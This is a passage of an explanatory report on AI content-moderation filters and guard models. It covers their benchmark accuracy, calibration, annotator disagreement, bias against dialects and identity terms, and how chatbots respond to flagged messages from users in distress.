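| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 93.3% |

WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, the same as ExpGuard. Most of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard comes from training on specialist examples. When Choi and colleagues left these out, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's. This suggests that a bank or a hospital could improve a general filter by adding examples from its own field to the training data.

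The size of the improvement is less certain. Choi and colleagues produced the specialist training and test messages in much the same way, so ExpGuard may have learned how GPT-4o words a harmful request about finance as well as what such requests mean. Real customers would word them differently. People with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal ones.

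The researchers' own examples also show that these labels can be debatable. One message labeled harmful is a question about how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal. A betting company might want to block the question, but a general chatbot could reasonably answer it.

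### Alarming words and implied insults

Everyday vocabulary can also trigger false alarms. PHTest is a collection of messages that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues used only the ones labelled harmless, so every flag was an error. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, Qwen3Guard-8B 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 5%. The smallest Granite Guardian model flagged 72%.

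A low flag rate on these messages isn't enough to recommend a filter. ShieldGemma-27B flagged 2% of them, but it had the second-lowest F1 on ToxicChat in the same study.

A filter can do well on one test of alarming words and poorly on another. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words and similar-looking questions that are harmful. WildGuard had the best F1 of any model on XSTest, 94.6%, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless messages in PHTest.

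Lek and colleagues tested what triggers a flag by feeding messages to the guard models a little at a time and recording the score at each step. In one set of examples, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdicts. Most of the guard models' scores jumped suddenly at such phrases, even when the phrase was not a sign of harm. LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually.

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a message and tries to predict them twice, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. If the hidden words are easier to predict on the second assumption, it flags the message. This is meant to let the whole message affect the verdict, not just one alarming phrase. The same model had an F1 of 77.6% on ToxicChat with this method and 75.7% when it simply predicted "safe" or "unsafe", so the method accounts for only a small gain on that test.

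Filters can also miss harmful messages that contain no alarming words. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write a friendly sign telling those families they'd be happier in some other town". Every word is polite, but the sign tells a group they are not welcome. Hu's test items include statements of this kind from ToxiGen, a collection of implied insults and harmless remarks about groups. The language model OLMo 2 did not flag one that excluded a group without using a slur. Llama 3.1 and Mistral wrongly flagged another item, someone's harmless statement about themselves.

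OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, would not be usable as filters with Hu's instructions. OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful items across all seven benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless ones. The study's four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm of kinds that their documentation does not cover.

People who deliberately reword a harmful message can lower a filter's recall further.

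### When annotators disagree

Every figure so far depends on the benchmark's labels being correct, but those labels can be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review by HaloGuard's developers of 1,420 cases in which its verdict differed from the label. They judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), accepted 648 as real HaloGuard errors, and left 41 undecided.

They concluded that the label was wrong for 77% of the harmful messages that HaloGuard had apparently missed, but for only 3% of its false alarms. They thought annotators had wrongly marked messages such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

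Many of these corrections seem sensible, but the review, like the relabelling for GuardReasoner, covered only cases that had counted against the model. The developers also judged the messages by the policy they had used to train HaloGuard, and another company might use a different policy.

When harmful messages are rare, a few wrong labels can have a large effect on a filter's measured recall. Suppose 700 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and annotators label all of those correctly but mistakenly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. A perfect filter would pass those 93 mislabeled messages, so its measured recall would be 88%.

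High agreement between annotators can also be misleading when few messages are toxic. Lin and colleagues report 96.1% agreement on a trial set of 720 messages, 7.2% of which were toxic. But two people who each marked 7.2% of the messages at random would agree 87% of the time, because they would both leave most messages unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the 96.1% is the average agreement between two annotators, kappa is about 0.71. That is good, but annotators could still disagree about many of the toxic messages.

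Researchers often remove disputed cases. Human raters scored ToxiGen's statements from 1 to 5, and Hu left out those with a score of 3. Choi and colleagues dropped examples when no two of their three labelling models chose the same category. Removing these cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the test becomes easier than real traffic, where the filter has to handle every borderline message.

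### Does a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of harm?

A filter is well calibrated if its scores match how often the messages are harmful, so about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 should be harmful. A company needs good calibration if it wants to read the scores as probabilities, for example to send doubtful messages to a human reviewer.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, which for a "safe" verdict means the probability of "safe". They then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct:

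ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of verdicts in group g and N is the total. Suppose a filter gives 100 verdicts in two groups. In the first group of 60, its average confidence is 95% and 80% of the verdicts are correct. In the second group of 40, its average confidence is 70% and 65% are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. They describe an ECE above 10 points as poor, and even WildGuard, the best-calibrated model on users' messages, averaged 14.4. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Errors varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4 points on a set of simple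 safety tests and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation test set.

Newer models are still miscalibrated. Lek and colleagues report an average expected calibration error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard-8B and 8.8 for their own LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the thirteen models they compared. On OpenAI's test set, LLaDA-Guard's error was 16.0 points.

A poorly calibrated filter can score badly at a fixed threshold even if it ranks messages well. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard-8B ranked toxic messages above harmless ones better than LLaDA-Guard did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.898 compared with 0.845. But its F1 was almost nine points lower at a threshold of 0.5. A company that could tune the threshold on its own traffic might therefore prefer Qwen3Guard. Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which did worse than loose mode on users' messages when Zhu and colleagues tested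 both.

One common correction is temperature scaling. The tester divides the total z, from which the filter calculates its probability, by a number T chosen on labelled examples:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Dividing a raw score of z = 4 by T = 2 lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, which is less overconfident. Hu found that choosing one value of T for each model reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction makes the scores easier to interpret, but it does not help the filter tell harmful messages from harmless ones because the messages stay in the same order.

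Hu also chose T on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, so the result does not show that the correction would work on a different kind of message. As with Perspective's scores, calibration also depends on the share of messages that are harmful. If a filter is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark that is half harmful, but only 0.5% of otherwise similar real messages are harmful, a real message that scores 0.8 has only a 2% chance of being harmful.

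A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) found that when thresholds were chosen on curated prompts to give a detector a 5% false-positive rate, the rate on real users' messages was 11.6% to 27.2%.

The same can happen to the workload of human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases. A version without calibration training decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three benchmarks it had not seen before, so reviewers would have received around three times as many cases as planned.

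The type of error a filter tends to make can also change from one test to another. In *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged harmless texts much more often than they missed harmful ones, although ShieldGemma-27B had flagged almost none of the harmless PHTest messages. A company can't assume that a filter known to be permissive will be permissive with its own users.

### What companies measure after launch

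Nearly all of these results come from fixed collections of messages, and developers often test their own models. ExpGuard and HaloGuard each have the highest average F1 on users' messages in their own developers' comparison, but neither comparison includes the other model. Results also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and GLiGuard's developers, for example, did not test it on ToxicChat.

Results from live systems are rarer, and they often include the number of flags but not how many were correct. For example, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology-related reroutings, but that figure does not show what share of the remaining reroutings were justified.

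*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of false alarms in a working product. It describes a system at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools are popular with teachers. Language models check samples of the chatbots' replies afterwards for problems ranging from unsafe advice to mathematical errors, and analysts look at the replies that fail. The system does not screen incoming messages. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures. A second model rechecked these failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, but a team can hardly rely on flags that another model so rarely confirms.

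MagicSchool changed the instructions so that only clear and serious problems would count, and chose a suitable model for each type of check. For many checks, it ran the same model several times and raised a flag only if every run found a problem. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%.

The new checks also caught all 570 examples of serious failures in a separate test set. But the team had written those examples to be unmistakable, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checks catch subtler problems, which the stricter rules may now let through. A live chatbot would also have to wait while the model checked a suspicious message several times.

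A model update can disrupt a filter that was working well. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy check, the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to spend time establishing that the replies had not become worse.

Live recall is much harder to measure than live precision. A company can estimate precision by having people read a few hundred flagged messages, but to estimate recall it has to find harmful messages among those the filter passed. In the example at the start of this section, the broad filter passes 975,600 messages, of which 500 are harmful, so reviewers would have to read almost 2,000, on average, to find one harmful message.

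A company can reduce this work by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting its estimate to allow for the uneven sample. But it also has to check some messages with very low scores, because the filter may give toxic messages very low scores too. When Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat, they saved time by treating 4,668 messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless without having people label them. Their trial set suggested that this would miss only about one toxic message in 48, but that estimate rests on a single missed message.

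## Whose harmless messages are blocked most often?

Filters are most likely to block a harmless message if it shares words with abusive ones. Gay people who mention their sexuality, speakers of African American English, and programmers who ask how to kill a process are blocked this way more often than most users. Current filters still make these mistakes, though how often varies widely between products.

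### How an ordinary word becomes evidence of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) described an early toxicity classifier at Jigsaw that gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

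To see what a classifier can learn from this, suppose that 960 of 10,000 comments are toxic, the same share as in the researchers' test set. Fifty of the comments contain the word "gay", of which about 29 are toxic and 21 are harmless. A comment containing the word therefore has a 58% chance of being toxic, compared with 9.6% for comments in general.

A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence would start from the general rate, a z of −2.2, and add about 2.5 for "gay". If the other words in "I am a gay man" have no effect, z is 0.3 and the score is 0.58, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the message. By the same calculation, "heterosexual" lowers the score to 0.06. More advanced models can use context to distinguish an insult from a self-description, but they need enough harmless examples to learn the difference.

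A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves, often affectionately. For example, some Black Americans greet friends with a variant of a racist insult. Researchers often collected training data by searching Twitter for words on a list of hateful terms. One such collection, which Alve and colleagues also used, contains 24,783 tweets, and annotators marked 83% of them as hateful or offensive. Annotators who knew nothing about the writer could easily mistake a friendly greeting for abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels then learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

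In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective scored a greeting containing a reclaimed slur at 90% for toxicity and "What's up, bro!" at 7%. In a test by Alve and colleagues, 9.0% of non-hateful tweets containing the same slur were labelled hateful, compared with 3.9% of those without it.

### What the first studies found

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of two collections of tweets. They used vocabulary to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, or in English more typical of white Americans. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white Americans. The corresponding rates for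 the second classifier, which wrongly marked tweets as abusive, were 26.0% and 4.5%.

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that called nearly everything offensive usually matched their labels. A company that compared only accuracy would have missed how often the classifier flagged harmless tweets.

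For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets and ran the classifiers on millions of other tweets. The classifier trained on the collection of 24,783 tweets marked 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones. All five classifiers marked Black-aligned tweets more often for at least one kind of abuse.

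Nobody had labelled the tweets in this second step, so these are flag rates, not error rates. Because part of the gap could reflect how often each group uses certain words, Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same slur or sexist insult. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

Sentiment tools have a related bias. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 systems from a competition on 8,640 short sentences. Many of the sentences came in pairs that differed in one word, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". Most systems gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender or race.

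The differences were small, however. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 21 gave higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men, and the average gap in these systems was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of that size would change whether a message is blocked only if its score were very close to the threshold.

### What recent audits find

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table shows the share of harmless texts each service flagged in two collections, ToxiGen and HateXplain. The insults in ToxiGen are mostly implied, while HateXplain has short social media posts, many of them openly abusive.

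| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 41.1% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 76.8% |

Perspective flagged few of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, but it also missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful.

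The researchers also replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54. The broader "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, and words for Latino people usually lowered it. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test, but OpenAI has since replaced the model behind it, so current figures may differ.

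Guard models show similar gaps. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on sentences from web pages, entered as if users had typed them. The table shows the share of sentences flagged, grouped by whom they mention. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
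| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers used only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged. The gaps may reflect what the sentences were about. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, so many were probably pornography or escort advertisements, and Llama Guard's flags may have been correct.

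Dialect greatly affects how often emotion models make mistakes. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those with many features of African American English.

Three African American annotators who speak the dialect decided which emotions the second group of tweets expressed. They usually saw more emotion than the other annotators, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap by overlooking anger. Three people can't represent a whole community, but the difference is far larger than the one Kiritchenko and Mohammad found by changing a single word. A filter that treats anger as a warning sign could add this bias to the bias it already has, and a voice assistant may also add transcription errors.

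*How AI Fails* (2025) suggests that dialect bias arises because dialects are rare in training data and models come to associate unusual language with toxicity. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested a similar idea on filters for image-generation prompts. It compared the effect of rewriting prompts in several dialects with the effect of adding typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount. The typing errors barely affected the filters' decisions, while dialect grammar often had a substantial effect, though Indian English had almost no effect beyond that of the typing errors. Unfamiliar text therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, and the features a dialect shares with the abusive training examples probably matter more.

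### Harmless questions with alarming words

The same thing happens to people who don't mention any group. "Kill" is common in threats, so a filter may block a programmer who asks, "How do I kill a frozen process?" In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, "kill", "gay" and "muslim" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen.

XSTest and PHTest both measure how often a filter flags harmless messages. As the previous section described, WildGuard did very well on XSTest but flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless messages in PHTest. A good score on one such test is therefore weak evidence that a filter will rarely block programmers' harmless messages.

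Some people use alarming words much more than others. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists education, journalism, legal analysis, defensive security and victim support among the legitimate contexts for such words. A nurse may ask about lethal doses every week, and someone whose partner has threatened them has to repeat the threat to ask for advice. Average false-positive rates don't show how often these people are blocked, because most users rarely need such words.

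### Languages other than English

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five filters in eleven languages, using test cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless cases share words with hate speech, for example because they quote an insult to reject it. The hateful cases contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows the results for two guard models in five of the languages.

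| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged harmless messages least often in Hindi, but they also missed far more hate in Hindi than in English. The low false-alarm rate is therefore probably a result of the models being worse at interpreting Hindi text.

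The differences in false alarms may be due to chance. Even if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 cases in each would have an expected gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the gap that chance would produce in their own test by shuffling results between languages. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, compared with an expected 11.6. The gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with an expected 23.5.

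For this model, language mostly affects which users go unprotected. But the false alarm rate of an older toxicity classifier in the same study did vary by language, from 39.1% in Dutch to 61.8% in Mandarin, more than chance would explain.

All these rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary traffic, because the cases are deliberately difficult. The guard models were also working outside their main purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. None of the eleven languages is especially short of training data, so results may be worse for languages that are. The researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, which develops moderation tools, but they did not test its products.

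### Are the labels wrong instead?

Most of these false alarms appear to be real errors, though some may be correct flags on texts that annotators mislabelled. Hartmann and colleagues checked a sample of 928 false alarms from the commercial services. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Even if every unsure case was hateful, at least 76% of each service's false alarms in the sample would be errors. The word-swapping tests, which do not depend on such labels, also show bias.

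The reply is stronger for the French cases in the eleven-language study. Native speakers marked 55% of the supposedly harmless ones as hateful, so a filter that flags them is not clearly wrong. In English, annotators agreed almost perfectly with the official labels, partly because the test included only cases whose labels most annotators had already agreed with.

Stranisci and colleagues report that their two annotators would keep 91.3% of the text that guard models flagged. The annotators were deciding whether to remove sentences from a language model's training data, so this figure is not a false-positive rate for chatbot screening. For example, they wanted to keep some advertisements for escorts so that sex workers would remain visible. A company could agree with them and still not want its chatbot to write such advertisements.

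Tests probably understate the bias against African American English because some of the labels they rely on are disputed. If annotators wrongly label a friendly tweet offensive and the classifier does the same, the test counts the classifier as correct. The 46.3% error rate that Sap and colleagues found includes only tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, so it leaves out friendly tweets that both the annotators and the classifier mislabelled.

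### What reduces these errors, and at what cost

The cheapest remedy with good evidence is to add harmless examples of the affected words. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to their training data, which made each identity term about as likely to appear in a toxic text as other words. They measured how uneven the false alarms were with this sum:

D = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

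Here FPR is the overall false-positive rate and FPR_t is the rate for sentences that contain the term t. D would be 0 if the rates were the same for every term. Adding the new passages lowered D by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly. The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, and nobody had to label the new passages by hand.

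This works only for words the developer thinks to include. Encyclopedia articles also don't help with reclaimed slurs, because they don't contain the friendly greetings in which people use those words. HaloGuard's pairs of harmful and harmless requests cover more situations but need much more data. The full collection has about 1.26 million examples, so the approach is expensive for a small company to copy.

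Changing what annotators are told can also help. Sap and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,351 tweets. Without further information, raters judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to think about the writer's likely race. Some raters may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

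Dorn and colleagues had speakers of the dialect do the labelling, which avoids relying on outsiders' guesses. But this is harder to organise, and each community needs enough annotators to show where its members disagree.

Separate thresholds can compensate for scores that are too high for one group. The older toxicity classifier in the eleven-language study typically gave harmless cases a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a shared threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the harmless French cases and 57.8% of the harmless Portuguese ones. Raising the Portuguese threshold would reduce those false alarms, but the classifier already missed 24.6% of hateful Portuguese cases and would then miss more. In both languages, it was little better than chance at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones, so new thresholds would mainly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

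Setting a separate threshold for each dialect is harder still, because the company would have to guess which dialect each user writes in, which often amounts to guessing their race. Users could also imitate a dialect to get a more lenient threshold. But a single threshold for everyone isn't neutral either. In the demonstration in *How AI Fails*, one dialect received more flags than the other at every setting.

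A company could also explain its flags and let users appeal. Software can find which words drive a score by hiding parts of a message and measuring how the score changes, as Hartmann and colleagues did. This takes many queries per message. Their analysis needed more than a million in total, and two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. If the explanation names "kill", the programmer can write "stop" instead. But a company can't reasonably expect a gay user who wants advice about coming out to leave out the word "gay".

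No published study seems to have measured how well appeals correct these errors in chatbots. Appeals would also leave most of the work to the people whose harmless messages the filter flags most often. At the rates Sap and colleagues found, 1,000 inoffensive messages in African American English would produce 463 wrongful flags to appeal, compared with 90 for the same number in white-aligned English.

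## What should happen to a flagged message, especially one from a person in distress?

The right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, but wrongly reporting someone to the police can do a lot. For a person in distress, a reply that takes the message seriously and includes a helpline looks better than a refusal. However, OpenAI's evidence for such replies comes mainly from ratings of the replies, not from what happened to the users.

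### What each response costs when the filter is wrong

Blocking and rerouting are only two of the options. For each response, the table shows the consequences of a false alarm and of missing a message that needed that response.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | The user gets no answer to a legitimate question | The chatbot may help with a crime |
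| Warn the user | An innocent user feels accused | The user carries on without learning the consequences |
| Answer with extra care | The reply is more cautious than it needs to be | The reply may encourage dangerous thoughts |
| Send to another model | The answer may be slower or weaker | A less suitable model answers |
| Show a helpline | The user is mildly annoyed | Someone in danger does not learn whom to call |
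| Ask a human to review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Nobody checks a case that software cannot judge |
| Alert a parent or friend | Someone learns a secret, perhaps a false one | Nobody close to the user knows to help |
| Suspend the account | The user loses access to their work | The user can keep planning with the chatbot's help |
| Report to the police | Police may question or detain an innocent person | A possible victim gets no protection |

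A simple calculation shows when a response is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, F the harm done by acting on a false alarm, and B the harm prevented by acting on a correct flag. On average, acting does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + B)

Suppose that showing a helpline needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and showing it to someone in real danger prevents 99. The company should then show it whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. If a mistaken police report does 400 units of harm and a justified one prevents 600, the company should call the police only when that chance is above 40%.

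These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible numbers, the threshold for reporting someone to the police would be much higher than the threshold for showing them a helpline. A company that uses one threshold for everything will either report too many people or show the helpline to too few. It also needs real probabilities, and a filter's raw score is often not one.

### How many users are in distress

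In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users belong in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

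ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the 2025 rate still held, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 3,100 full-time staff, and false alarms would add to the work. If 0.05% of messages were true cases, even the narrow filter from the earlier example would be right about only 26% of the messages it flagged. With the invented numbers above, 26% is enough to justify showing a helpline but not calling the police.

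Most people in distress will therefore get an automatic response. The response must do little harm to a user who is only tired or is writing a novel about someone in despair.

### Three replies to a user who feels hopeless

A user who writes "I failed my exams again and I feel hopeless" may be disappointed, depressed or thinking about suicide, and neither the message nor its negative polarity shows which.

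The company could treat the flag like any other and send a refusal, such as "I can't help with that." This guarantees that the chatbot says nothing dangerous. But the user has not asked for anything forbidden, and a refusal may suggest that the subject is shameful or that nobody wants to hear about it. The disappointed student also gets no advice about the exams.

A fixed message with a helpline number is better. Clinicians can check the wording once, and the message appears even when the main model would have responded badly. However, it isn't tailored to what the user has said. Someone who gets the same message after every sad remark may stop reading it, and the helpline number is useless if it's for the wrong country.

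Referring a person in distress to help may achieve little if the rest of the conversation is harmful. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true. The CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones.

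The third option is to tell the main model about the risk and let it write the reply. The model could say that failing again after so much work must be painful, then ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. If the user says yes, the model can give a helpline number and encourage them to contact someone they trust. Otherwise, the conversation can return to the exams.

Asking a question also helps with messages that no filter can interpret without more context, such as the one about the cat and the letters. Asking "What are the letters for?" barely inconveniences a user who is only moving abroad, and the answer may show whether the user is in danger.

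OpenAI published an example of how it wants a model to reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledged the fear but said clearly that no aircraft can do this. It suggested a breathing exercise, offered a crisis number and advised talking to a professional or a friend, then asked what felt most frightening.

A model can still misjudge the risk, or treat an ordinary bad day as an emergency. The safest design is probably to have the model write the reply and separate software add a helpline number whenever the estimated risk is above a low threshold. The user then gets the number even if the model omits it.

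### How well do careful replies work?

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI reroutes some distressed users to reasoning models, which it believes apply safety guidelines more consistently. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. On suicide and self-harm, the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o. The reduction was 39% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

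OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model's replies met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The conversations were deliberately hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

These results suggest that training can improve the replies, at least by OpenAI's own standards. They do not show whether a careful reply helps more than a fixed helpline message, because each comparison was between replies written by a model. They also do not measure what users did next. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so many messages may have no single best reply.

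A company could learn more by randomly varying the reply to users whose risk seems low, then recording how many open the helpline link or keep talking about how they feel. Such an experiment would be hard to justify among users at high risk.

Outside tests of ChatGPT's replies to teenagers were much less encouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts, run before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers that August. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Institute considered warranted. A reply without a referral may still be kind and sensible, but including a helpline number is the easiest part of a good reply to automate.

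The Institute gets part of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says that they have no say in its results.

### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenager's. OpenAI may notify a linked parent if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe.

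When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts, its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute concludes that the system probably relies on the account's history rather than on how serious a statement is.

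Waiting for a longer history before alerting a parent may reduce false alarms, which matter because the teenager may be unhappy about that same parent. But a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time may then get no help from the system, and a parent who trusts the alerts may take the lack of one as a good sign.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional version for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names a friend, relative or carer in advance. If the software detects a possible danger and a reviewer judges it acute, OpenAI notifies the contact. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the alert contains no part of the conversation, only a general notice that the user discussed self-harm in a worrying way. OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour, and either person can end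 the arrangement at any time.

Because users choose the contact themselves, a false alarm is less likely to reach someone who could hurt them, but the most isolated users may have nobody to name. In mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*, Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, which helped develop the feature, says that social connection protects people in distress. The article also reports OpenAI's warning that an alert may not reflect the user's exact situation. Evans's point is a good reason to involve a friend, but it does not show how often a friend who receives an automatic alert manages to help.

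### Warning users and pausing their accounts

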